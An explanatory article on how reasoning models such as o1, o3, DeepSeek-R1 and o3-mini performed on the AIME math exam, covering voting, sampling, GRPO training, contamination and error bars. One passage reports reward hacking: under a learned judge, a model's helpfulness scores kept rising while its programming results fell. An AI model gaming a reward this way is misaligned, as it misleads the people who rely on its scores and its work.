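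Now suppose the model is still right 40% of the time, but gives the same wrong answer in 50% of attempts, perhaps because it tends to overlook the same case. The right answer still appears about 26 times, but the wrong one appears about 32 times. If a coin flip settles ties, the vote is right only about 20% of the time, half as often as a single attempt. More attempts make this worse. With 1,000 attempts, the expected counts are 400 and 500, and the right answer almost never wins.

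*Which Answers Agree?* (2026) gives a similar example, in which 12 of the model's responses to a question are wrong. The expected accuracy of the vote is 20.5% if all 12 agree and 97.8% if they all differ. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) points out that an answer that appears only 20% of the time can win if all the other answers differ from one another.

*When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that as the number of attempts grows, the vote settles on the model's most common answer, whether or not it is correct. A large vote therefore pushes the score on each problem towards zero or one. The total rises if the most common answer is correct on more problems than it is wrong. But *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) reports that voting hurt small models on most of a set of hard science problems.

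The number of attempts needed depends on how close the vote is. By a rule of thumb in *Solving Quantitative Reasoning Problems with Language Models* (2022), it takes at most about

$$k = \frac{4}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

attempts to identify the most common answer with 95% confidence, where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the two most common answers. In the first example the gap is 35 percentage points, so 33 attempts are enough. A gap of 10 points could take 400. By this rule, a vote of 64 is dependable when the gap is at least 25 points.

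### Ranking a thousand attempts

More attempts fairly soon stop improving the result of a vote, but they keep raising the chance that at least one attempt is right. A learned scorer, which rates each attempt much as Qwen2.5-Math's reward model does, can pick out those rarer correct answers without the answer key. If the right answer appears in 10 of 1,000 attempts and a wrong one in 500, the vote picks the wrong one, but the scorer can still pick the right one if it rates those ten solutions more highly.

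The result depends on how good the scorer is. With 1,000 attempts, a correct solution is more likely to appear, but so is a wrong one that the scorer rates highly. *When More Sampling Hurts* notes that both voting and selection with a scorer sometimes get worse with more samples.

o1 got 25 answers right by voting among 64 attempts and about 28 by ranking 1,000 attempts. Most likely, o1 could find the right answer to three problems but gave a wrong one more often. Some of the gain might instead come from close votes that more attempts would have settled. OpenAI did not publish the result of a vote among 1,000 attempts, which would separate the two effects. For the small Qwen2.5-Math model with Python, ranking beat voting by eight correct answers, but that model had far more room to improve.

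OpenAI's programming results show how much a score can depend on choosing which answers to submit. OpenAI trained a version of o1 further on programming and entered it in the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics under the contestants' rules, which allowed 50 submissions per problem. The system wrote many candidate programs and chose among them using test cases and a learned scorer. It scored 213 points, compared with an average of 156 for submissions chosen at random. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, it scored 362, above the gold-medal threshold. The model could evidently write many correct programs that the system failed to select.

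*Inference-Time Scaling for Complex Tasks* (2025) found that every model it tested on AIME 2025, including later reasoning models, scored higher when a verifier chose the best of five attempts.

### Was o1 "among the top 500 students"?

OpenAI opened its announcement by saying that o1 "places among the top 500 students in the US" on the AIME. Later in the announcement, it based this claim on the score of 13.9, which it got by having o1 attempt each problem 1,000 times and using a scorer to choose among the attempts. The opening did not mention this method, which no student could use.

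However, the claim is probably true, or close to true, for all three o1 scores. In 2010, 6,528 students took one of the two papers. According to MAA counts, 405 scored 11 or more, 208 scored 12 or more, 99 scored 13 or more and 27 scored 14 or more. Scores were higher in 2024, so more students probably reached each of these marks. The 2010 AIME II is a closer match, since its mean of 5.91 was near the 2024 means of 5.89 and 5.45. The estimates below apply the percentages from the 2010 AIME II to a field of 5,500 to 6,500 students. The last two columns show the AMC 12A score that a student with the same AIME result would have needed to reach the 2024 USAMO cut-offs, which Areteem lists as 245 with AIME I and 220 with AIME II.

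| o1 result | AIME score | Estimated standing in 2024 | AMC 12A needed with AIME I | AMC 12A needed with AIME II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 11.1 | top 440–530 | 134 | 109 |
| Majority vote of 64 | 12.5 | top 110–260 | 120 | 95 |
| 1,000 attempts, ranked | 13.9 | top 25–130 | 106 | 81 |

With a single attempt, o1 would rank around 500th, and its voted score would place it comfortably within the top 500. Its score of 13.9 would rank higher than the label "top 500" implies. That score is also above the cut-offs for the top one percent in the neighbouring years, which were about 13 in 2023 and 12.7 in 2025. The voted score falls just short of both cut-offs, and the single-attempt score is well below them.

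OpenAI did not explain where the number 500 came from. It may come from the olympiads, since MAA's *AMC Policies* gives about 500 as the total selected for the USAMO and USAJMO. But those students don't necessarily have the 500 highest AIME scores, because selection also depends on AMC scores and the junior olympiad has its own places.

OpenAI also stated that 13.9 was above the USAMO cut-off, but qualification also depends on an AMC score, which o1 did not have. The lowest AMC 12A score that qualified for the 2024 AIME was 85.5, the top 5% began at 112.5, and the top 1% began at 136.5. A student with 13.9 on AIME II would have reached the USAMO with any qualifying AMC 12A score. A student with 13.9 on AIME I would have needed 106 on the AMC 12A, still below the top 5%. With o1's single-attempt score on AIME I, the student would have needed 134, close to the top 1%. The AMC 12B requirements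 were three points higher with AIME I and eight points higher with AIME II.

The o1 model would probably have achieved the AMC score it needed alongside 13.9 on the AIME. Sixteen correct answers and nine blanks on the AMC give 109.5 points, and most AMC problems are much easier than AIME problems. OpenAI's conclusion was reasonable, but readers could easily have thought it described a model answering each question once.

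The AMC cut-offs for that year are also slightly suspect because the AMC 10A and 12A leaked in 2023, although the 12A cut-offs were lower than those for the 12B. The MAA confirmed the leak and traced it to a single test site.

### How observers read the jump

Understanding AI called o1-preview "easily the biggest jump in reasoning capabilities since the original GPT-4". It considered the major models of the previous nine months no more than incremental improvements on GPT-4, and reported that puzzles the new models couldn't solve were surprisingly difficult to write. In one test, a story described people moving marbles between jars, and the model had to give the final count in each jar. GPT-4o could follow about 50 steps but not 70. The new models could follow up to 200 but made many mistakes at 250. Each step was easy, so the test mainly measured how many steps a model could follow without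 a mistake, which also matters on the AIME.

The same article found clear weaknesses in the new models, which could not find a route around closed streets on a simple city grid. In a chess position where Black could take the queen with a pawn, GPT-4o suggested the capture, while o1-preview suggested an illegal move. The author also found the new models no better than other leading models at reasoning about language, and suspected that OpenAI had no automatic way to generate suitable training data for this kind of reasoning.

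ARC Prize was more reserved. On its public puzzles, o1-preview scored 21.2%, compared with 9% for GPT-4o and 21% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it took about ten times as long as Claude. ARC Prize's explanation was that o1 does well on problems it can solve by reusing familiar patterns of reasoning, but still struggles when a problem requires a new one. That would help explain why o1-preview beat GPT-4o by 35 points on the AIME and by only 12 on the puzzles. ARC Prize could not test this explanation because it had no access to the training data.

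Researchers who work on machine-checked proofs discussed the announcement the same day in the thread *OpenAI "Learning to Reason with LLMs"* (van Doorn, Topaz and Rute, 2024). Rute compared the approach to successful methods in formal theorem proving, which also combine search at test time with reinforcement learning. Rute considered the AIME score high compared with earlier models' scores and wanted to see more tests on mathematics.

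### The full o1 and o1 pro mode

OpenAI released the full version of o1 on 5 December 2024, along with o1 pro mode, which uses more compute to answer each question. Pro mode came with a new $200-a-month subscription, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Pro*. *Higher Reasoning*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives the AIME 2024 scores.

| Model | One attempt | Out of 15 | Right in all four of four attempts |
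|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 78% | 11.7 | 67% |
| o1 pro mode | 86% | 12.9 | 80% |

OpenAI added the stricter test in the last column to show pro mode's main benefit, reliability. A presenter at the launch conceded that the single-attempt gains "may look small", according to GoTranscript's *OpenAI Launches O1 Model and ChatGPT Pro Tier*.

The four-attempt scores also show that o1 solved most problems nearly every time and that its failures were concentrated on a minority of hard ones. If o1 had the same 78% chance of solving each problem, it would have gotten all four attempts right on only 37% of them ($0.78^4$). It actually did so on 67%, or about 20 of the thirty. Pro mode raised that number to 24.

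Pro mode scored 12.9 out of 15 (86%), which was close to the top one percent of students but below the 93% that OpenAI had reached in September by ranking 1,000 attempts. OpenAI did not disclose how pro mode worked, so the extra compute may have gone into longer reasoning, several attempts, or both.

The reported scores for o1-preview varied between announcements. OpenAI reported 44.6% in September. The December comparison gave 50%, according to Beebom's *OpenAI introduces ChatGPT Pro*, and a post by OpenAI (2024) later that month gave 42.0%. The highest and lowest scores differ by eight points, or more than one problem on a fifteen-problem paper, even though the model and exam were nominally the same. The four-point difference between the September and December scores for o1 is therefore too small to show that the model had improved.

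The later post introduced a version of o1 for developers, which scored 79.2%. That was much higher than o1-preview's score, though the new version used 60% fewer reasoning tokens on average. Developers could also set how long the model should think, an option ARC Prize had found missing in September.

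## December 2024 and January 2025: o3 is announced and DeepSeek publishes its training method

OpenAI announced o3, the successor to o1, on 20 December 2024, fifteen days after releasing the full version of o1. A chart in the announcement showed o3 scoring 96.7% on AIME 2024, or 29 of the 30 problems. OpenAI again said little about how it had trained the model. A month later DeepSeek, a company in Hangzhou, released a model that matched o1 on the AIME and published its training method. In DeepSeek's paper, one model's score rose during training from about two out of every fifteen problems to almost twelve out of fifteen.

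### The o3 announcement

Willison (2024), in *Live blog*, recorded the figures in OpenAI's chart.

| Model | AIME 2024, December chart | Out of 15 | One attempt, September |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 56.7% | 8.5 | 44.6% |
| o1 | 83.3% | 12.5 | 74.4% |
| o3 | 96.7% | 14.5 | |

The labels Willison noted don't specify a sampling method. But the chart's figures for o1-preview and o1 exactly match the scores OpenAI had published in September for majority votes over 64 samples, so the o3 figure is most likely a majority-vote score too. It also corresponds to a whole number of problems, as a majority-vote score should. The Express Tribune's *OpenAI unveils new o3 models for diverse tasks* (2024) reported that o3 missed one question.

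An average score of 14.5 means full marks on one paper and 14 on the other. Only about 0.4% of students scored 14 or 15 in 2010, and o3's score is also well above the top-one-percent cut-offs for 2023 and 2025. o3 probably scored lower on a single attempt. Voting had added nine percentage points to o1's score, and the same gap would put o3 at about 88%, or 13.2 out of 15, which is still near the top one percent.

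o3 missed one problem where o1's vote had missed five. The improvement over OpenAI's best earlier result was smaller, since o1 had already reached about 28 of thirty when a learned scorer ranked 1,000 attempts.

The largest gain in the announcement was on ARC Prize's visual puzzles. o1 had scored between 25% and 32%, depending on its compute setting, while o3 scored 75.7% at a low setting and 87.5% at a high one. ARC Prize ran the low setting with 6 samples per puzzle and the high one with 1,024, which took 172 times as much compute. OpenAI was evidently willing to use a lot of compute for o3's headline results, but it did not say how much the AIME score required.

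SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI details o3 reasoning model with record-breaking benchmark scores* (2024) noted that OpenAI had not explained how o3 works or when customers could use it. Safety researchers could apply for early access, but the public had to wait until April 2025. OpenAI (2025) then said that it had increased both reinforcement learning compute and test-time reasoning by another order of magnitude, and that performance was still improving. The improvement continued the trend in the charts published with o1, but OpenAI still did not describe the algorithm.

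### Training on answers that a program can check

In January 2025, DeepSeek released two reasoning models, R1-Zero and R1, for anyone to download. It described their training in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), which it later revised. In September, the journal Nature published a version with the same AIME scores, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025).

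R1-Zero had the simpler training. DeepSeek started with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a 671-billion-parameter model trained only to predict text, and applied reinforcement learning without first showing it worked solutions to imitate. In a short prompt, DeepSeek told the model to write its reasoning and then its answer, each between its own markers, but put no other constraint on the reasoning.

For each mathematics problem, a program gave a reward of 1 if the final answer matched the known one and 0 otherwise. The model earned a second reward, with equal weight, for using the markers correctly. The 26,000 mathematics questions ranged from regional contest problems to international olympiad problems. DeepSeek also used programming problems, multiple-choice science questions and logic puzzles, all of which a program could grade.

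AIME problems suit this method, as they suit machine testing, because a program can mark the answers and guesses rarely succeed. On a science question with four options, one random guess in four would be rewarded. AIME problems also need long solutions, which encourages the model to learn to plan, check its work and start again. Science News' *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models* contrasts such problems with the older use of reinforcement learning to make chatbots pleasant to read, where the reward depends on subjective preferences. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists automatic checking as one reason reinforcement learning became central to reasoning models.

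DeepSeek left mathematical proofs out of the training because it is hard to tell whether a proof is correct. The reward also did not depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a bad argument that reached the right number scored as high as a good one. The AIME has the same weakness because it grades only the final answer.

For reasoning tasks, DeepSeek decided against training another model to judge each solution, a method used for Qwen2.5-Math. It did so because a model under long training tends to find answers that the judge scores too highly, a problem known as reward hacking. DeepSeek saw this happen with a learned judge of helpfulness, whose scores kept rising while the model's results on programming problems fell.

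### Group relative policy optimisation

The reward tells the training program which answers were right, but the program still has to turn this into a change in the model. DeepSeek used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), in which "policy" means the model and the probabilities it gives to different answers. The model writes a group of $G$ answers to the same question, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the rest of the group:

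$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for answer $i$, and $A_i$ is its advantage, which is positive when the answer did better than the group's average. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

Consider a group of eight answers, two of them correct, and ignore the reward for format. The rewards are two ones and six zeros. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} \approx 0.433$. The advantages are therefore

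$$A_{\text{correct}} = \frac{1-0.25}{0.433} \approx 1.73, \qquad A_{\text{wrong}} = \frac{0-0.25}{0.433} \approx -0.58$$

Training pushes each correct answer up three times as strongly as it pushes each wrong one down. Since there are three times as many wrong answers, the advantages add up to zero.

The algorithm then adjusts the model to increase this objective, averaged over many questions:

$$J = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big[\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i,\, 1-\varepsilon,\, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta D_i\Big]$$

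The ratio $\rho_i$ is the probability that the updated model gives to answer $i$, divided by the probability that the model gave it when it wrote the answer. Before the update every ratio is 1, so in the example the objective is zero. Suppose that an update makes each correct answer 10% more likely and each wrong answer 5% less likely. Leaving out the penalty $\beta D_i$, the objective rises to

$$\frac{2 \times 1.10 \times 1.73 - 6 \times 0.95 \times 0.58}{8} \approx 0.065$$

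Clipping limits how far one group of answers can move the model. If $\varepsilon$ is 0.2, the algorithm stops rewarding further increases in a correct answer's ratio once it passes 1.2. At a ratio of 1.5, the unclipped term would be 2.60, but the formula uses the smaller, clipped value of 2.08. The limit matters because DeepSeek generated 8,192 answers at a time and used them for 16 successive updates, so by the last update the model differed slightly from the one that had generated the answers. For the first stage of R1's training, DeepSeek set $\varepsilon$ to 10, a very loose limit. It found that a tighter limit discarded too much of the training signal and a looser one could make training unstable.

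The last term, $\beta D_i$, is a penalty for drifting away from a reference model, an earlier copy of the model:

$$D_i = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi} - 1$$

where $\pi$ and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ are the probabilities that the current and reference models give to the answer. $D_i$ is zero when the two are equal. If the current model finds the answer twice as likely as the reference model does, $D_i$ is about 0.19. DeepSeek set $\beta$ to 0.001, so the penalty is only about 0.0002, and it replaced the reference model with the latest version every 400 steps. The model could therefore move a long way from its starting point over a full training run.

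A correct answer is reinforced more strongly when fewer answers in its group are correct. If a share $p$ of the group is correct, the advantage of a correct answer is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, which is 2.65 when one answer in eight is right and 0.38 when seven are. If all eight answers are right or all eight are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the model learns nothing from the group. A problem is therefore useful for training only if the model sometimes solves it and sometimes fails.

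Training assigns a single advantage to the whole answer, so when the model makes a mistake, notices it and still reaches the right result, the mistake is reinforced along with the correction. Over many answers, training should reinforce checking more than mistakes, because answers that include checks are right more often.

An older algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), uses a second model, often as large as the first, to predict the final reward from a partly written answer. This prediction is especially hard for long reasoning, because the first model may later abandon what it has written. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves the memory and computation that a second model needs. In DeepSeek's comparison on MATH, PPO did much worse than GRPO with its usual settings but almost as well after careful tuning, so GRPO's main advantage was convenience. According to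 *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* (2026), GRPO has since become the default for this kind of training.

### R1-Zero's rise during training

At each training step, R1-Zero generated 16 answers to each of 32 questions, or about 5.3 million answers over 10,400 steps. DeepSeek tested the model on AIME 2024 throughout training. The last column below again uses the 2010 AIME II for comparison.

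| R1-Zero | AIME 2024 | Out of 15 | Approximate standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training, one attempt | 15.6% | 2.3 | bottom quarter |
| After training, one attempt | 77.9% | 11.7 | top 4–8% |
| After training, majority vote | 86.7% | 13.0 | top 2% |

This run took the model from well below the median qualifier to near the top of the field. It lasted about 198 hours on 512 graphics processors. DeepSeek estimated the cost at $202,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per processor-hour. That estimate excludes earlier experiments and the much larger job of training the base model.

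R1-Zero's accuracy improved most on harder problems. On MATH, which has five difficulty levels, it soon reached 90–95% on the three easiest and stayed there. Its accuracy on level 5, the hardest, rose from about 55% to 90%.

Its answers also grew steadily longer. DeepSeek counted words associated with second thoughts, such as "wait", "mistake" and "verify", and found five to seven times as many by the end of training. In one example, an intermediate version of the model was solving an equation with nested square roots. It squared both sides twice and reached an awkward fourth-degree equation, then wrote "Wait, wait" and went back to the original equation to examine its steps. GPT-4-class models had rarely recovered from a bad start this way.

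DeepSeek attributes the longer reasoning entirely to the model's own adaptation, but it also doubled the limit on answer length during training. The limit was 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps, and both answer length and performance jumped when DeepSeek raised it. The word "wait" also became much more frequent after about step 8,000. The model did learn to reason at greater length without being shown examples, but some of the late improvement depended on the higher limit.

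The size of the base model mattered too. DeepSeek's early attempts with models of 7 and 16 billion parameters produced no meaningful improvement on the AIME, and the models began to repeat themselves as their answers grew longer. Clear gains appeared only with models of 32 billion parameters or more. In a later experiment, though, a 7-billion-parameter model that already specialised in mathematics reached 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the version of that model with ordinary training.

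The AIME 2024 problems may have been in the base model's training data, which ran to July 2024, five months after students sat the exam. DeepSeek removed any text that shared a sequence of ten tokens with a test question or solution, but acknowledged that this can't catch paraphrases. It also used the exam as its main validation set when choosing between models and methods, which would tend to favour choices that happened to suit those thirty problems. The reinforcement learning used only competition problems from before 2023. Contamination can hardly explain most of the rise, because the base model had been trained on the same data when it scored 15.6%, and R1 later scored 75% on AIME 2025.

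### R1 and o3-mini reach o1's level

R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and sometimes switched between English and Chinese. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in several stages and tested each on AIME 2024.

| Stage | AIME 2024, one attempt |
|---|---|
| R1-Zero | 77.9% |
| Base model after imitating a few thousand readable solutions | 59.0% |
| After reinforcement learning on reasoning | 74.0% |
| After imitating about 800,000 selected examples | 78.1% |
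| R1, after a last round of reinforcement learning | 79.8% |

R1 scored 12.0 out of 15, about level with the December version of o1, which scored 79.2% (11.9 out of 15). R1's extra training stages made it a much better assistant, but they added only two points to the AIME score that R1-Zero had reached through reinforcement learning alone.

DeepSeek also reported trying two more elaborate methods without success. The first rewarded each step of a solution, but it was hard to define a step and judge whether it was right. The second was a tree search like the one in the Go program AlphaGo. Text allows far more possible continuations than a board game, and DeepSeek could not train a model to judge them well enough. Some observers had expected o1 to rely on this kind of search. R1 matched o1's AIME score without it, though this does not establish how OpenAI trained o1.

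R1 solved 61.8% of a set of 366 competition problems from 2024, writing an average of 8,793 tokens of reasoning per problem. It used fewer than 7,000 tokens on the easy problems and more than 18,000 on the hardest. GPT-4o solved 24.7%, writing an average of 711 tokens. Voting among several GPT-4o attempts did not close the gap, even when those attempts together used more tokens than R1. R1 can return to an earlier mistake within one long attempt, while GPT-4o's separate attempts can't build on one another.

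On 31 January 2025, OpenAI (2025) released o3-mini, a smaller, cheaper model related to o3. Users could choose low, medium or high reasoning effort, which set how long the model reasoned. According to OpenAI, o3-mini was comparable on AIME 2024 to o1-mini at low effort and to o1 at medium effort, and it beat both at high effort. *DeepSeek-R1* lists o1-mini at 63.6%, which suggests that o3-mini scored about 9.5 out of 15 at low effort. The comparison with o1 suggests about 12 at medium effort. The text description of OpenAI's chart gives 83.6%, or 12.5 out of 15, for high effort, but it is a less certain source than the chart itself.

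The same model could therefore gain about three problems per paper from longer thinking alone. On the 2010 AIME II, that gain would have moved a student from roughly the top fifth to the top 2–4%. o3-mini also made o1's level of performance much more widely available, because it was the first reasoning model that ChatGPT offered to free users.

### Does the training add ability?

Reinforcement learning might have taught R1-Zero to solve problems that its base model could not. Or the base model might already have solved them occasionally, and training might have made it do so more often. A score from one attempt per problem can't distinguish between these explanations.

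Researchers have tried to separate them with pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability $p$ on each attempt, then

$$\text{pass@}k = 1-(1-p)^k$$

Suppose a base model solves a problem in 1% of attempts. Its chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) is 92%. If training raises the single-attempt success rate to 80%, that rate rises by 79 points, but pass@256 rises by only eight. If the base model could never solve the problem, training it to the same 80% would raise pass@256 from zero to almost 100%.

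Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, applied this test to open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. On six sets of mathematics problems, including AIME 2024, they compared each base model with a version trained by reinforcement learning. The trained models scored higher when each model had one attempt, but the base models overtook them as the number of attempts rose into the tens or hundreds. Two of the trained models had particularly strong AIME scores and led by nearly 30% with one attempt, but their base models eventually overtook them as well.

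On AIME 2024, a base model could solve nearly every problem that its trained version could solve. Yue and colleagues also measured how likely the base model was to write the trained model's solutions to two AIME problems, and found that these solutions resembled the ones it already tended to produce. In a separate experiment, training raised the single-attempt score on the training problems from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell. The models had become more reliable but less varied, and they no longer solved some problems that they had previously solved on rare occasions.

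Luck affects this test more as the number of attempts grows. Guessing a random whole number from 0 to 999 would solve 64% of AIME problems at least once in 1,024 attempts. Yue and colleagues therefore read the solutions to the AIME problems that the models solved less than 5% of the time. The base model had solved seven of these. They set one aside as ambiguous and found valid reasoning for five of the other six. The trained model had solved six, four of them with valid reasoning. Most of the base model's rare successes were therefore not lucky guesses, but there were too few problems to show which model could solve more of the exam without luck.

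The training was also much lighter than DeepSeek's. Many of the models were trained only on GSM8K and the MATH training set, whose problems are mostly easier than the AIME's, and the researchers' own runs capped answers at 8,192 tokens. When they raised the number of answers per question from 8 to 32, the trained model's pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still overtook it. Yue and colleagues left open whether much larger training runs would change the result.

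DeepSeek's own evidence is mixed. It concluded that base models already have substantial potential for complex reasoning, and its failures with small models suggest that reinforcement learning needs a base model with some existing ability. The web pages in its training data included many answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have learned some reasoning habits from them. The successful experiment with the mathematical 7-billion-parameter model partly addresses this concern. That model came out in August 2024, before o1, so it could not have learned from o1's answers, but it might still have occasionally solved the same problems before reinforcement learning.

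R1 solved 90% of the AIME 2024 problems at least once in 64 attempts, only ten points more than its single-attempt score. The same figure for its base model would be the most direct evidence about R1, but DeepSeek's comparison table has no AIME score for the base model.

Models can gain new abilities by imitating a stronger model, a method called distillation. DeepSeek trained a 7-billion-parameter model on R1's solutions, and it scored 55.5% on AIME 2024, or 8.3 out of 15. Yue and colleagues found that this model beat its base model at every number of attempts per problem they tested. A distilled 32-billion-parameter model scored 72.6%, while a model of the same size trained with DeepSeek's large-scale reinforcement learning scored 47.0%. The smaller models learned reasoning from R1 that they had not developed on their own, but these results don't show how R1 acquired it.

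The design of GRPO gives some reason to expect Yue and colleagues' result. The algorithm can reinforce only answers that the model writes. If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, a group of 16 answers has only a 1.6% chance of containing a correct one, and the model learns nothing from the other groups. *Context Bootstrapped Reinforcement Learning* describes this shortage of rewards as especially severe in domains and styles of reasoning that a model hasn't seen.

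However, the limit may change during training. A model that becomes reliable on easier problems may begin to solve harder ones often enough to learn from them. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) builds on this idea and argues that a suitable sequence of training problems can enable a model to do things its base model could not.

For small models with modest training, the evidence favours the view that reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more likely to produce solutions it could already find. The evidence for this is much weaker for R1, and there is no comparable public test of o1 or o3. The dispute also depends partly on what counts as ability. The exam allows one answer per problem, and by that standard R1-Zero's gain of more than nine problems per paper was a real improvement, even if its base model could occasionally have found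 all of the solutions.

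## February 2025: the first test on problems published after the models

By the end of January 2025, OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini and DeepSeek's R1 had all scored around 80% on AIME 2024. The exam was a year old by then, so the models' training data might have included its problems. DeepSeek had also used it to choose between versions of its models.

The AIME papers of 6 and 12 February 2025 allowed a much cleaner test. OpenAI had released o3-mini on 31 January, six days before the first paper, and o1, R1, GPT-4o and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet were all older. Developers could not have trained any of these models on problems that the MAA had not yet published.

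### How MathArena ran the test

MathArena is a testing project run by researchers at ETH Zurich and INSAIT, a research institute in Sofia. Balunovic and colleagues took the thirty problems from both exam papers, checked the text for errors by hand, and gave each problem to each model four times. They told the models to reason step by step and put the final answer in a box, and that the answer was a whole number from 0 to 999. Each model's score was its pass@1 averaged over the four answers, with no voting.

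The researchers used the settings that each developer recommended and tested each model only once per competition. Repeated tests with different settings would have let them tune a model to the exam, which is a mild form of contamination. They also capped each answer at 64,000 tokens.

A program marked the answers. Each model gave 120 answers, so a single marking error would change its score by 0.8 points. To catch such errors, the researchers checked by hand the suspiciously short answers, which might have been cut off, and those where the right number appeared in the reasoning but the program had missed it. A second language model also judged each answer, and a person settled any disagreement between it and the program.

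MathArena published the scores and the models' full answers on a public website. The first results appeared within about a week of AIME I.

### The scores

The table shows MathArena's results for nine models, or settings of a model, that were available before the exam.

| Model | Correct answers of 120 | AIME 2025 | Out of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini (high) | 104 | 86.7% | 13.0 |
| o1 (medium) | 98 | 81.7% | 12.3 |
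| o3-mini (medium) | 92 | 76.7% | 11.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84 | 70.0% | 10.5 |
| o3-mini (low) | 58 | 48.3% | 7.3 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 40 | 33.3% | 5.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 30 | 25.0% | 3.8 |
| GPT-4o | 14 | 11.7% | 1.8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4 | 3.3% | 0.5 |

The best reasoning model scored 75 percentage points higher than GPT-4o on the same thirty new problems, with the same testers and rules. Contamination can't explain that gap. The median student solved six problems on each paper, so GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still scored far below the typical qualifier, while o1, R1 and o3-mini at every setting scored above that level. In DeepSeek's own test on this exam, R1 scored 75%, or one and a half more problems out of thirty than in MathArena's test.

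The three o3-mini rows show how much of the score came from longer reasoning. Across the contests MathArena ran, o3-mini wrote an average of about 2,500 tokens per problem at low effort, 6,900 at medium and 14,500 at high. Its AIME score rose 28 points from low to medium effort and another ten from medium to high. GPT-4o averaged 814 tokens per problem and Claude 3.5 Sonnet averaged 542.

Running o1 once through a competition cost $24 on average, compared with $1.92 for o3-mini (high) and $0.72 for R1.

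### Where the best models lost points

*AI did well on the 2025 AIME* (2025), a blog post from the week after AIME I, went through the exam's problems and the answers from o1 and o3-mini (high). Both models did well on the first twelve problems, solved Problem 13 in some attempts, and could not solve Problems 14 or 15.

On Problem 15, about triples whose cubes sum to a multiple of 2,187, both models tended to try to prove that all three numbers must be multiples of 9. The post gives a counterexample, the triple (1, 3, 314):

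$$1^3 + 3^3 + 314^3 = 30{,}959{,}172 = 2{,}187 \times 14{,}156$$

On Problem 14, a hard geometry problem, o1 gave the right answer once, but its reasoning was completely wrong. That answer added 0.8 points to its total.

Models lost other points through careless errors. Problem 5 concerns eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. To be divisible by 11, such a number must have digits that sum to 18 in the odd positions and 18 in the even positions. o3-mini worked this out in every attempt. But in one attempt it listed eight sets of four digits as summing to 18 when three of them, including {1, 3, 5, 8}, sum to 17, so its final count was wrong.

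Students make such slips too, probably more often. In Problem 4, the solutions fall into two groups of 51 and 67, but the pair (0, 0) belongs to both, so the answer is 117. The models got this right every time, while students on a forum reported answering 118. The post's author concluded that patience and accuracy account for part of the models' advantage over students.

### Did o3-mini reach the top one percent?

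Balunovic and colleagues give 84.4% as the score of the top one percent of human participants, but do not state whether the figure is the group's lowest score or its average. It equals 12.67 out of 15, which no student can score on one paper.

If the 84.4% were the average score of the top one percent of students, some of them would have scored 12 or less, so the cut-off would have been 12 at most. That seems too low, because the cut-off was about 13 in 2023, when the mean score was nearly two points lower than in 2025. In 2010, the cut-off across both papers was also 13, and the top one percent averaged about 13.5. The 84.4% is therefore more likely to be an estimate of the cut-off, perhaps interpolated between whole scores or averaged over several exams. For example, the mean of 12, 13 and 13 is 12.67.

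On that reading, a student in 2025 needed 13 correct answers to reach the top one percent. o3-mini (high) averaged 13.0, o1 averaged 12.3 and R1 averaged 10.5. On the 2010 AIME II, a score between 10 and 11 put a student in roughly the top 8–13%.

o3-mini's margin over 84.4% is 2.3 points, less than one problem out of thirty. To see whether such a small margin means anything, one needs an error bar. MathArena treats each answer as an independent trial, like a coin flip that comes up correct with probability $\hat p$. The 95% error bar for $N$ answers is then

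$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{N}}$$

For o3-mini (high), $\hat p$ is 0.867 and $N$ is 120:

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.867 \times 0.133}{120}} \approx 0.061$$

The score is therefore 86.7% plus or minus 6.1 points, a range of about 81% to 93%.

But four answers to the same problem are not independent, because a model that solves a problem once will probably solve it again. If the four answers always agreed, the last three would add no information, and $N$ would effectively be 30. The error bar would double to 12.2 points. More generally, if $r$ is the correlation between answers to the same problem, the effective number of answers is

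$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{120}{1+3r}$$

A correlation of 0.5 gives 48 effective answers and an error bar of 9.6 points.

Repeated attempts at the same problem agree in part. Liu and colleagues found that o1-mini solved an average of 60.3% of a set of AIME 2024 problems per attempt, but could be expected to solve 15.6% in all of sixteen attempts. The two figures would be equal if the result for each problem never changed between attempts, and the second would be about 0.03% if every attempt had an independent 60.3% chance of success.

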